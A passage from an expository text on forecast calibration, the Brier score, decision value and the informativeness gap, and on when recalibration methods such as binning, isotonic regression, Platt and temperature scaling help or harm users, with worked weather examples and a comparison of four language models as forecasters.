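NOAA has the best calibration, resolution and Brier score, so choosing it involves no trade-off. The choice among the others is harder. ASSA is well calibrated but has the lowest resolution. SIDC has twice ASSA's miscalibration but a better Brier score, because its resolution is so much higher. MCSTAT has about the same resolution as SIDC, but it is so miscalibrated that its Brier score is worse than ASSA's. Even so, users who take the forecasts at face value do better with MCSTAT than with ASSA at thresholds up to about 30%, and better with ASSA above 50%.

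A more extreme case comes from the forecasts of stronger flares, where the Japanese institute NICT stated only probabilities of 0% or 100%. Such a forecaster is calibrated only if it is never wrong, and NICT's infinite logarithmic score shows that it was wrong at least once. It still had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasters. In a comparison with three of the others, taking NICT's forecasts at face value was best for most decision thresholds, though not for very high ones. The evidence is limited, since flares of this strength occurred on only about 15 of the 431 days.

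An average of several people's forecasts can also be less calibrated than one person's forecasts but have a better Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of whether the US economy would shrink in the next quarter, for 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006. The average forecast in a survey of professional forecasters had more miscalibration than one frequent participant's forecasts (0.045 against 0.019), but it had nearly twice the resolution (0.104 against 0.053) and a better Brier score (0.118 against 0.143). With so few quarters, chance inflates both the miscalibration and the resolution, but the difference in Brier score doesn't depend on how the score is split into these components.

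In the better-known medical example, the calibrated forecast probably leads to better decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using records of 2 million British patients. They compare how well the models sort patients using the AUC, the probability that a random patient who develops the disease had a higher forecast than a random patient who doesn't. Relabelling that keeps the forecasts in order doesn't change the AUC. The NICE Framingham model sorted very slightly better than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated the risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. If 20% really is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile,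 many of the extra men would be better off without it. NICE Framingham's lead of 0.005 in AUC is very unlikely to make up for treating them.

Medical researchers usually measure such effects by net benefit, which Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, describe as weighing true and false positives by the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment. For a threshold $t$, it is

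$$\text{net benefit}=\text{share of true positives}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\text{share of false positives}.$$

Never protecting has a net benefit of zero. Someone who believes F protects on 24 wet days and 16 dry ones, so at a threshold $t$ of 40% the net benefit is $0.24-\tfrac{2}{3}(0.16)=0.13$. At 80% it is $0.24-4(0.16)=-0.40$. Multiplying net benefit by $1-t$ gives the average saving compared with never protecting, when the loss is 1.

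Some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" when it makes a model worse than both treating everyone and treating no one. This amounts to comparing the model with B, the base-rate forecast, because a user who believes B either always protects or never does. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, consider this definition too narrow. A model can beat both policies even though miscalibration makes it considerably less useful. For example, suppose F had assigned 50% instead of 10% to 30 of the drier days, 3 of which were wet. If protection costs 3, a user who believes F pays 240, compared with 300 for B, but correcting the 50% to 10% would reduce the total to 180.

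When choosing between two miscalibrated models, only the difference between their regrets matters. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but hardly changed the differences in net benefit between models with similar miscalibration. When two models are similarly miscalibrated, the one that sorts patients better for the decision is still the better one to act on.

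### Calibrated forecasters that cannot be ranked

The ranking of two calibrated forecasters can also depend on the user, as it did for the one who identified 10 certainly wet days and the one who identified 30 certainly dry days. This can happen even when their Brier scores are equal. Suppose it rains on half of the days, and two calibrated forecasters, G and H, cover them:

- G says 0% on a quarter of the days and 2/3 on the rest.
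- H says 100% on a quarter of the days and 1/3 on the rest.

G is certain about some dry days and H about some wet ones. Both have a Brier score of $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. Swapping "wet" and "dry" turns one forecaster into the other, so they also have the same logarithmic score, the same AUC, and the same value of any other score that treats the two outcomes alike.

But which forecast is better for a user depends on the cost of protection. Suppose rain costs an unprotected user 1. If protection costs 0.2, G's user protects on three quarters of the days and pays an average of 0.15 a day. H's user protects every day, because even H's lowest forecast, 1/3, is above the threshold of 0.2, and pays 0.20. If protection costs 0.8, G's user never protects and pays an average of 0.50 a day. H's user protects only when rain is certain, which costs an average of 0.20 a day, and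 is unprotected in the rain on a quarter of all days, which adds 0.25, for a total of 0.45. G is better for users with a threshold below 50%, and H is better for users with a threshold above it.

Tossing a coin each day to decide which of two calibrated forecasters to believe doesn't help. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the resulting forecasts are calibrated but aren't more refined than either forecaster's unless one forecaster was already more refined than the other.

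Now suppose H forecasts 40% instead of 1/3. H is no longer calibrated, and its Brier score rises to 0.170, slightly worse than G's 0.167. But the user who pays 0.8 for protection takes the same actions as before and still pays 0.45 with H and 0.50 with G, so H remains the better choice for this user. The change to 40% harms only users with thresholds between 1/3 and 40%.

Which of two calibrated forecasters is better can also change more than once as the user's decision threshold rises. In an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the true chance of the event is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. One forecaster gives the exact chance when it is below 25% or above 75%, and says 50% otherwise. The other gives the exact chance when it is between 25% and 75%, but says 12.5% when it is lower and 87.5% when it is higher. The first is better for users with thresholds below 25%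 or above 75%, and the second is better for everyone else.

In practice, it seems uncommon for one calibrated forecast to be better than another for every user. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study calibrated predictions of average amounts, with insurance in mind. They compare predictors by their Lorenz curves, which show how much of the total predicted amount comes from the cases with the lowest predictions. If the curves of two calibrated predictors don't cross, one predictor beats the other under every suitable score, but they call such curves "very rare in practice". If the curves cross once, the predictors can still be ranked, but only for a narrower class of scores. In artificial data modelled on a public forecasting survey, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) likewise finds pairs among ten forecasters in which neither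 is better for every user. These forecasters made only 21 predictions each and needn't be calibrated, so that example is weaker evidence about calibrated forecasters than Delong and Wüthrich's remark.

### The informativeness gap

When neither forecaster is better for everyone, it helps to know how much is at stake in the choice. The informativeness gap of Feng and colleagues measures this as the largest advantage that any user can gain by believing one forecaster instead of another:

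$$\text{gap}(1,2)=\max_{\text{decision problems}}\,(U_1-U_2).$$

To limit the stakes, the gap covers only decision problems in which the weather changes the result of each action by at most 1. The gap depends on the order of the forecasters, so gap(1,2) and gap(2,1) can differ. If both are positive, each forecaster is better than the other for some decision-maker.

Searching through every decision problem would be impossible, but Feng and colleagues prove that it is enough to look at cost–loss users. The curve $S(t)$ from the test of refinement shows what such a user saves by believing a calibrated forecaster, when protection costs $t$ and unprotected rain costs 1. For a miscalibrated forecaster, the conditional frequency $p(x)$ takes the place of the stated $x$:

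$$K(t)=\sum_{x\le t}\nu(x)\,(t-p(x)).$$

The gap is twice the largest difference between the two forecasters' curves:

$$\text{gap}(1,2)=2\max_t\,[K_1(t)-K_2(t)].$$

The 2 appears because the limit on stakes allows a cost–loss user with a loss of 2. Suppose this user pays $2t$ for protection and also receives a payment of 1 on every wet day, protected or not. Rain then leaves the user 1 better off with protection and 1 worse off without it, which is just within the limit. The payment is the same whichever forecaster the user believes, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

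For forecasters 1 and 2 in each row, the gaps are as follows.

| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Gap of 1 over 2 | Gap of 2 over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 0.60 |
| F | B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| G | H (calibrated) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Feng and colleagues' first weather predictor | Always 50% | 0.49 | 0 |

The last row is their own example of an uncalibrated forecaster that everyone should prefer to a calibrated one. It rains on half of the days. The forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on 99% of wet days and a 0% chance on 99% of dry days. On the remaining 1% of days it gives 49% or 51%, but it rains on 51% of the days with the lower forecast and 49% of the days with the higher one. This error is tiny and rare, so no user loses more from it than they gain from the 0% and 100% forecasts. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but no user does better by believing it instead.

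For two calibrated forecasters, gap(2,1) is zero exactly when Blackwell's ordering ranks the first at least as high as the second. The ordering only ranks forecasters, while the gap also measures the size of the difference. The gap also applies to miscalibrated forecasters, but there it need not agree with Blackwell's ordering, because it assumes that users take forecasts at face value. For example, the gap of A over B is zero even though A is sufficient for B and a user who knew A's record would often prefer A.

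The gap is easy to estimate because calculating $K(t)$ doesn't require the conditional frequencies. $K(t)$ is the average of $t-y$ over all days, with days whose forecasts are above $t$ counted as zero. The estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the record.

A drawback of the gap is that tiny changes in the forecasts can change it a lot. Suppose one forecaster always says 50%, while the earlier forecaster says 50.01% before dry days and 49.99% before wet ones. Their forecasts differ by only 0.01 percentage points, but the gap of the constant forecast over the earlier forecaster is about 0.5. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that reliably tracks the gap must jump in this way.

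### Choosing between language models

Feng and colleagues tested the measure on four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. These are well behind today's best models, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the measure than as a guide to AI forecasting. The models gave probabilities for ten kinds of event, two about rain and eight about rises in the price of Bitcoin. For rain, the researchers gave the models five measurements, such as humidity and air pressure, and told them to use nothing else.

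Two comparisons show what information the gap adds to the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). A lower Brier score or ECE is better, while a higher gap favours the model in that row.

| Event | Model | Brier score | ECE | Gap over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a given day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Bitcoin up by $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 |
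| | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 |

For rain, Gemini has the better Brier score and Qwen has slightly better calibration. For Bitcoin, the two models are nearly tied on both measures. The gap clearly favours Gemini in both cases.

The curves behind the gaps show which users benefit from each model. In the rain forecasts, Gemini's largest advantage is at a threshold of 65%. If unprotected rain costs 1, a user with that threshold who believes Gemini's forecasts saves 0.108 a day more than one who believes Qwen's. There, 82% of Gemini's forecasts are on the same side of the threshold as the actual frequency of rain and so lead to the right action, compared with 60% of Qwen's. Qwen's largest advantage is 0.041 a day, at a threshold of 23%, and the curves cross near 50%. A provider who knows nothing about its users has a reason to offer Gemini, because Gemini's largest advantage is greater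 than Qwen's. But the gap doesn't depend on how many users have each threshold. If most of them have thresholds near 23%, Qwen is the better model to offer.

A large gap also doesn't show that either model is worth believing. A forecast that always gives the base rate $\bar p$ has a Brier score of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is at most 0.25, when the event happens half the time. Both models scored above 0.28 on the Bitcoin question, so they did worse than a calibrated forecaster who knew only how often the price rose by that much.

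Among the 60 pairs of models across all ten events, one model was rarely at least as good as the other for every user, but the shortfall was often small. At least one of the two gaps was 0.05 or less in more than 80% of the pairs, and 0.1 or less in essentially all of them. Some of these pairs were near-ties in both directions. In nearly 60% of all pairs, though, one gap was at most 0.1 and the other was larger, so a provider could choose one model knowing that no user would lose much and some would gain more.

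## Can recalibration make decisions worse?

Perfect recalibration cannot hurt someone who has only the forecast, but in practice an analyst has to estimate the correction from past forecasts and outcomes and apply it to later forecasts. Let $U$ and $V$ be the face-value result and decision value of the original forecast, and $U'$ and $V'$ those of the corrected one. For a user who takes the numbers at face value, the correction changes the average result by

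$$U'-U=\underbrace{\big[(V-U)-(V'-U')\big]}_{\text{fall in calibration regret}}-\underbrace{(V-V')}_{\text{lost decision value}}.$$

An estimated correction may merge forecasts that should lead to different actions, which makes them less useful for decisions. It may also assign wrong probabilities, which can increase regret.

### Four common methods

If the forecasts come from a statistical model, the analyst should use only cases the model was not trained on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that reusing the training cases can make calibration look better than it is.

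Histogram binning is the simplest method. The analyst divides the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of past forecasts, and works out how often the event happened in each bin. The analyst then replaces each later forecast with the frequency for its bin. For example, if the event followed 12 of 40 past forecasts between 50% and 60%, then 51% and 59% both become 30%. The method can correct errors that vary in any pattern across bins, but it removes the differences between forecasts in the same bin.

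Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data, merging neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. When higher forecasts go with lower frequencies, this merging can destroy a good signal. The forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain before dry days and 49.99% before wet ones separates the days perfectly, but isotonic regression changes both forecasts to 50%.

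Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. To use it on a probability $x$, the analyst first converts $x$ to log-odds, which also have no upper or lower limit:

$$z=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The next step is to multiply by one number, add another, and convert the result back to a probability:

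$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz+b)}}.$$

The analyst chooses the $w$ and $b$ that give the best logarithmic score on the past record. The correction is one-to-one unless $w$ is zero. It assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the stated log-odds. Forecaster A states only two probabilities, so a line fits exactly, and $w=1.45$ and $b=-2.79$ turn A's 90% into 60% and 60% into 10%. If a forecaster states many different probabilities, there may be no line that fits them all.

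Converting forecasts to log-odds lets Platt scaling leave every forecast unchanged, by setting $w=1$ and $b=0$. A version that puts $x$ straight into the curve has no such setting, so it makes a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) examines a related case, in which analysts discard most of the cases without a rare event before training a model to predict it. This inflates the odds by a constant factor, which a change in $b$ can undo on the log-odds scale. The version without log-odds can't undo it properly, but it usually still improves calibration because the original forecasts are so much too high, so the problem is easy to miss.

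Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a single number $T$, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. The correction is one-to-one, but it leaves 50% unchanged and never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't turn A's 60% into 10%. A's logarithmic score keeps improving as $T$ grows, so the fitting procedure pushes both of A's forecasts ever closer to 50%.

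| Method | Does it merge forecasts? | What it assumes about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Yes, all those in the same bin | The event is about equally frequent throughout each bin |
| Isotonic regression | Yes, wherever the observed frequency fails to rise | Higher forecasts never go with lower frequencies |
| Platt scaling | No | True log-odds are a straight-line function of stated log-odds |
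| Temperature scaling | No | The same, with a line on which 50% stays at 50% |

### Merging forecasts that call for different actions

Forecaster D is calibrated and says 50% on 50 days, of which 25 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. An analyst who doesn't know that D is calibrated applies histogram binning with two bins, one for forecasts up to 50% and one for higher forecasts. All of D's forecasts fall into the lower bin and become 30%.

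If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, D's user originally protects on the 50% days and pays 250 in total, but after the correction never protects and pays 300. If protection costs 2, the user originally pays 150, but after the correction protects every day and pays 200. A longer record would not help, because the frequency of 30% is already exact.

Narrower bins would have kept D's forecasts apart, but real models can lose a lot of accuracy when binning merges their forecasts. Resin tested histogram binning on models that sort small photographs into 100 classes, correcting each class separately. The average miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point), but the share of photographs the models classified correctly also fell, from 78% to 48%. Gupta and Ramdas had ranked this method first in 2022, but they measured only calibration error. With isotonic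 regression, the models still classified 77% correctly.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model and one dataset. They fitted the corrections on one part of the data and used another part to compare Brier scores before and after correction. Since relabelling can't reduce refinement loss, only better calibration could improve the expected score. Binning methods did well on expected calibration error but often made the Brier score worse. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins the steps with sloping lines and so merges fewer forecasts.

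In 832 of these experiments, which used yes-or-no questions and mostly older types of model, uncorrected forecasts beat about half of the competing methods on average, and even the best correction beat only about 60%. Corrections did much better on image classifiers.

### Fitting noise in a short record

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the record contains only ten days with that forecast. An analyst replaces the 30% with the observed frequency of rain on those days. For a user with a threshold of 40%, the original forecast already leads to the right action, so the correction can only do harm. There is a 15% chance that more than four of the ten days were wet. The corrected forecast would then be 50% or higher, and the user would start paying 4 for protection against an average loss of 3. With 100 days in the record, the probability of such a mistake falls to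 about 1%.

The same reasoning shows how bad a forecast must be before a short record can improve it. If the true frequency is $p$ and the record has $n$ days with the forecast $x$, the squared error of the observed frequency averages $p(1-p)/n$. Replacing $x$ with that frequency improves the expected Brier score only if

$$|x-p|>\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When the true frequency is 30%, recalibrating on ten days of data helps only if the forecast is off by more than 14 percentage points. This threshold falls to about 5 points with 100 days of data and 1.4 points with 1,000 days.

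Noise can do the most damage when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance of rain, protection costs 4, and the unprotected loss is 1,000, then protection is worthwhile, because the average loss without it is 50. But if the record has only ten days with this forecast, there is a 60% chance that all of them were dry. The corrected forecast is then 0%, and the user stops protecting. Analysts who use isotonic regression therefore often move its 0% and 100% forecasts slightly inwards. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) describes the same problem in insurance, where isotonic regression may set the lowest premium to match a single customer's claim. The guide recommends the method for inspecting calibration but describes its results as often too crude for setting prices.

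Recalibration methods that estimate fewer numbers are less vulnerable to small samples. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Each correction was fitted to between 32 and 8,192 cases. Platt scaling, which estimates fewer numbers, did better with fewer than about 2,000 cases. Recalibrating with even very few cases still improved the forecasts, probably because the boosted trees were so badly calibrated beforehand.

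Berta and colleagues found a similar pattern for events with several outcomes. Matrix scaling, which estimates $K(K+1)$ numbers for $K$ outcomes, was barely better than temperature scaling, which estimates one. However, the best method on average also estimated $K(K+1)$ numbers, with penalties suited to the amount of data and the number of outcomes. A flexible correction can therefore work well if something keeps it from fitting noise.

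### Correcting a forecaster who has changed

Recalibration can make decisions worse if the forecaster changes after the correction is fitted. Suppose an analyst correctly works out that A's 90% should be 60% and A's 60% should be 10%. A then studies the record and starts forecasting 60% and 10% on the same two groups of days. If protection costs 4 and rain without it costs 10, someone who believes A's new forecasts pays 220 over 100 days. But the analyst's software still applies the old correction, which turns 60% into 10% and, with Platt scaling, 10% into about 0.2%. Someone who believes the corrected forecasts never protects and pays 300.

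The events can also change while the forecaster stays the same. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) recalibrated image classifiers and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. Recalibration worked well for recent models on ordinary and mildly distorted pictures. On a much harder set of photographs, some models had a higher expected calibration error after recalibration than before.

The size of the harm depends on the measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted recalibration temperatures on clear satellite images and tested them on cloudy ones. Recalibration barely changed the expected calibration error across the cloudy images overall and increased it under heavy cloud, but the logarithmic score was still better than without recalibration.

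*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another, where the calibration error didn't consistently improve. The temperatures were below 1, which made the forecasts more extreme, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. These results don't show how much worse anybody's decisions became, since that depends on whether the recalibrated probabilities cross a threshold for action.

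### Harm from a one-to-one correction

Platt scaling and temperature scaling lose no information, so a user who knows how to interpret the corrected forecasts can make decisions as good as before. But decisions may get worse if the user takes the corrected probabilities at face value, even when the correction was fitted to a long record of forecasts and outcomes and the relationship between them has stayed the same.

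Forecaster F says 90% on 40 days and 10% on the other 60. The true frequencies are 60% and 10%, so only the 90% forecast needs correcting. But temperature scaling shifts both forecasts by the same amount in opposite directions. The best temperature for the true frequencies is about 1.74, which turns 90% into 78% and 10% into 22%. The Brier score improves from 0.186 to 0.172, but the 10% forecast, which was correct, is now 12 points too high.

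If protection costs 8 and unprotected rain costs 10, the correction reduces the total expense from 380 to 300, because the user stops protecting when F gives a 90% chance of rain. If protection costs 1.5, the threshold for protecting is 15%. The user then starts protecting on the 60 drier days as well, and the total expense rises from 120 to 150.

### A test of six methods

Feng and colleagues tested how often recalibration harms some user in this way. They used the same forecasts as in their comparison of four language models on ten events, which gives 40 cases. In each case they fitted six corrections on a random 45% of the data and tested them on the remaining 55%. The six were the four methods above and two others:

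- Bayesian binning averages many ways of dividing the forecasts into bins, giving more weight to those that explain the record better.
- Scaling binning first fits a smooth curve (Platt scaling in this test), then sorts the results into bins and replaces each one with the curve's average in its bin.

For each correction, they calculated the informativeness gap of the raw forecast over the corrected one, which is the most that any user could gain by believing the raw forecast instead. Temperature scaling did worst. In nearly half of the cases, the raw forecast was better by more than 0.05 for some decision problem. Histogram binning was second worst, at about 30%. Scaling binning did best, and the other three methods were in between.

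A gap of 0.05 means that if rain costs an unprotected user 10, then at some cost of protection the user would be 0.25 a day better off with the raw forecast. That loss is substantial, but it is the worst case over all decision problems, and other users may gain more. The raw forecast F has a gap of about 0.14 over its corrected version, so the correction would count as harmful in this test. But the corrected version has a gap of 0.24 over F, so the users who benefit most from the correction gain more than the worst-off users lose.

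A likely reason for temperature scaling's poor result is that it can't move forecasts across 50%. Some of the Bitcoin events happened on only about 6% of days. If a model gives such an event a 60% chance, temperature scaling can at best bring the forecast down towards 50%. The poor result can't come from lost information, because the method is one-to-one.

The percentages are uncertain. The Bitcoin data cover about 400 days, which leaves at most 180 days for fitting and about 220 for testing. Eight of the ten events are price rises on those same days, so the 40 cases are far from independent. Choosing the worst decision problem after seeing the test data tends to overstate the harm. But the random split puts days from the same period into both the fitting and test sets, so the test largely misses the harm from conditions that change over time. Newer language models may make different errors.

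Feng and colleagues then changed what the correction methods try to minimise. Platt scaling and temperature scaling normally choose their numbers by the logarithmic score alone. The new objective is

$$\alpha\times\text{logarithmic score}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{gap}(\text{reference},\text{corrected forecast}),$$

where the reference replaces each stated probability with its observed frequency in the fitting data. The second term penalises a correction if some user would do much better with those frequencies. Temperature scaling then did less harm at every tolerance that the researchers considered. Platt scaling improved at some tolerances, and scaling binning improved only slightly. The researchers allowed a different $\alpha$ for each event, including $\alpha=1$, which is the ordinary method, so some of the improvement may come from this extra freedom.

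### Kadane and Fischhoff's objection

The examples so far correct forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, consider a more ambitious correction, which would apply to every probability that a person states about anything. They prove that such a correction must leave the probabilities unchanged, under four assumptions:

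- The corrected probability is $f(p)$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $f$ is the same for every event.
- The stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.
- The corrected probabilities are coherent too.
- For any number $n$, the person can name $n$ events that they consider equally likely, exactly one of which must happen.

The last assumption is easy to satisfy. Anyone with a smooth probability distribution for tomorrow's temperature can divide it into $n$ equally likely ranges.

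Because the person's probabilities are coherent, each range has a stated probability of $1/n$, and so a corrected probability of $f(1/n)$. The corrected probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

$$n\,f(1/n)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(1/n)=1/n.$$

Now combine $k$ of the ranges into one event. Its stated probability is $k/n$, so its corrected probability is $f(k/n)$. Coherence requires this to equal the sum of the corrected probabilities of its parts:

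$$f(k/n)=k\,f(1/n)=k/n.$$

So $f$ leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged. If $f$ also never reverses the order of two probabilities, it can't change the numbers between those fractions either.

A correction that breaks this rule can cost a user money. Suppose a person considers three temperature ranges equally likely, and an analyst applies temperature scaling with $T=2$ to each probability separately. Each 1/3 becomes about 0.414. A user who believes these probabilities would pay up to 0.414 for a ticket that pays 1 if the temperature falls in a particular range. All three tickets would cost about 1.24 at that price, but together they always pay 1.

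The proof doesn't rule out correcting a particular kind of event. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who overstates the chance of rain. Changing an 80% chance of rain to 70%, and the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, may make the forecasts more useful. The corrected probabilities are coherent, but they don't satisfy the first assumption because the correction depends on the event. The analyst needn't also change the same forecaster's 80% chance of frost to 70%.

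The kind of event matters when recalibrating an overconfident person's probabilities. Such a person might give a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing an unknown quantity, but that is too narrow. They therefore also give a 50% chance that the quantity is outside the range. The first probability is too high and the second is too low, so no single replacement for 50% can correct both.

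The proof also doesn't apply to methods that correct a whole distribution at once, because each new probability can then depend on all the old ones. Temperature scaling for several outcomes is one such method, and it would leave three equal probabilities at 1/3. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) proposes a method for recalibrating people's complete probability distributions with a single adjustable number.

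People's stated probabilities may also be incoherent, and then the second assumption fails and the proof doesn't apply. But Kadane and Fischhoff warn that these probabilities depend on how the questioner asks for them, so the right correction can differ from one set of questions to another. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, perhaps because they expect a certain level of difficulty and don't adjust enough when the questions are harder or easier. Suppose they give an average probability of 70% both on hard questions, where they get 60% right, and on easy ones, where they get 80% right. A correction learned from the hard questions would lower 70% to 60%. On the easy questions, this would increase the error from 10 percentage points to 20.

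## When does the argument against recalibration fail to apply?

An analyst who knows which questions are hard can do better than applying the same correction to all of them. In the example with hard and easy questions, the analyst could lower 70% to 60% on the hard ones and raise it to 80% on the easy ones. This correction depends on more than the stated number, so the data processing argument doesn't rule out its making the forecasts more informative.

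The inequality behind the argument is a theorem, so it can fail only when one of its assumptions doesn't hold. Even then, a modified version is often still true, but it may no longer imply that recalibration can't help, or that perfect recalibration does no harm.

### Corrections that use more than the forecast

Forecaster B gives a 30% chance of rain on all 100 days. Suppose 50 of those days are in winter and 50 in summer, and it rains on 25 of the winter days and 5 of the summer days. A correction that uses the season changes B's 30% to 50% in winter and 10% in summer. The forecast's information about rain rises from zero to 0.15 bits, and its Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.170. If protection costs 4 a day and rain on an unprotected day costs 10, the lowest possible expense over the 100 days falls from 300 to 250.

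Write $S$ for the season. The new forecast is $g(X,S)$, and the data processing inequality becomes

$$I(Y;\,g(X,S))\le I(Y;\,X,S).$$

The corrected forecast can give users more information than the old forecast alone, but not more than the old forecast and the season together. All of the added information comes from the season, so users who already knew how often it rains in each season gain nothing.

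Foster and Hart extend the split of the score to this case by allowing days with the same forecast to go in different bins. Sorting B's days by season splits the score of 0.210 into a miscalibration of 0.040 and a refinement loss of 0.170. B is calibrated over the whole year but not within either season. A forecaster who is calibrated within each group on a list is called multicalibrated, a term from research on fairness.

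The time between forecast and event can matter in the same way. Brown's short-term icing forecasts needed correcting but the outlooks didn't, so a single correction for both would make the outlooks worse or leave the short-term forecasts too high. But separate corrections are each based on a shorter record, so chance affects them more.

A correction can also use recent outcomes. If it rains for 50 days and then stays dry for 50, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling wet days from dry ones. After the first day, a correction that predicts the same weather as the day before is wrong only once, on day 51.

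Foster and Hart study a more modest use of past outcomes, which replaces each forecast with the average outcome so far on days with that forecast. In the long run, this does as well as the best fixed relabelling under any proper scoring rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. The guarantee doesn't extend to every bounded rule, and it doesn't cover a cost–loss user, whose penalties jump at the threshold.

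For example, suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and the original forecast never changes. The running average is then 50% before each later wet day and above 50% before each dry day. If protection costs 5, unprotected rain costs 10, and users protect only when the forecast is above 50%, they protect on all the dry days and none of the wet ones. They pay an average of 7.5 a day, whereas a fixed forecast of 50% would have cost them 5. Foster and Hart solve this by sorting the days by both the old and new forecasts and doing as well as the best relabelling of these finer bins. Their method works for all bounded rules, and it lets users ignore the old forecast without losing anything in the long run.

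### The record as an extra input

A fixed correction learned from a forecaster's record is valuable to users who don't know that record. It gives them information about the forecaster, though it uses no new evidence about tomorrow's weather. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) compares such information to the key to a code, which is worthless without the coded messages but makes them more valuable. The paper gives the similar example of a weather forecast and information about the forecaster's qualifications.

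Suppose it rains on half of the days, and an app shows a red or a blue dot that indicates the weather correctly 90% of the time. A new user thinks there is a 70% chance that red means rain and a 30% chance that blue does. If they treat red as rain, they can expect to be right 66% of the time ($0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1$). Replacing the dots with the correct probabilities of rain raises this to 90%.

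The inequality still holds if we count the record as an input. The corrected forecast is computed from the stated forecast and the record, so it can't give the user more information than those two together.

### Rules tied to the stated number

Recalibration can also help someone who knows a forecaster's record but isn't allowed to act on it. Suppose a law requires protection whenever the official forecast exceeds 50%. Users of Forecaster A have to protect every day, even if they know that it rains on only 10% of the days when A says 60%. If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, perfect recalibration cuts their total from 400 to 220, as it does for users who believe A.

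The inequality for information still holds, but the proof for decisions doesn't cover this case. That proof requires that a user of the old forecast can copy whatever a user of the new one does, which the law forbids here. The proof also doesn't cover forecasts that influence the event. For example, publishing a higher probability that a bank will fail might cause customers to withdraw their money.

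### Users with evidence of their own

Perfect recalibration can destroy useful information if users have other evidence. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin each day and gives a 40% chance of rain for heads and 60% for tails. The user sees a second fair coin, and it rains exactly when the two coins differ. The user can work out the first coin from the forecast, and so knows whether it will rain. But it rains half of the time after either forecast, so perfect recalibration changes both to 50%, and the user can no longer work out the first coin.

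Recalibration makes no difference to someone who can't see the second coin. But the user who sees it could work out the forecaster's coin from the original forecast and predict the weather perfectly. After recalibration, this user knows only that rain has a 50% chance. If protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, their expense over 100 days doubles from 200 to 400, because they protect every day instead of only on the 50 wet days.

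Let $W$ be the user's own evidence. The data processing inequality still holds, in the form

$$I(Y;\,g(X),W)\le I(Y;\,X,W).$$

The left-hand side is zero here and the right-hand side is 1 bit. Merging forecasts with equal conditional frequencies loses no information only if the frequencies are also equal for each value of $W$, and here they are not.

Börgers and colleagues describe a more realistic interaction of this kind, taken from a 1993 economics paper by Dow and Gorton. One analyst knows whether a technology company's lead engineer is leaving to found a competitor, and another knows whether the engineer's project is likely to succeed. A departure is bad for the company if the project is promising but good if it is likely to fail, so each analyst needs the other's information to tell whether their own is good or bad news.

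A one-to-one correction avoids the problem. Changing 40% to 49.9% and 60% to 50.1% makes the forecasts almost calibrated and still lets the user identify the coin. Publishing the original forecast next to the corrected one would also work.

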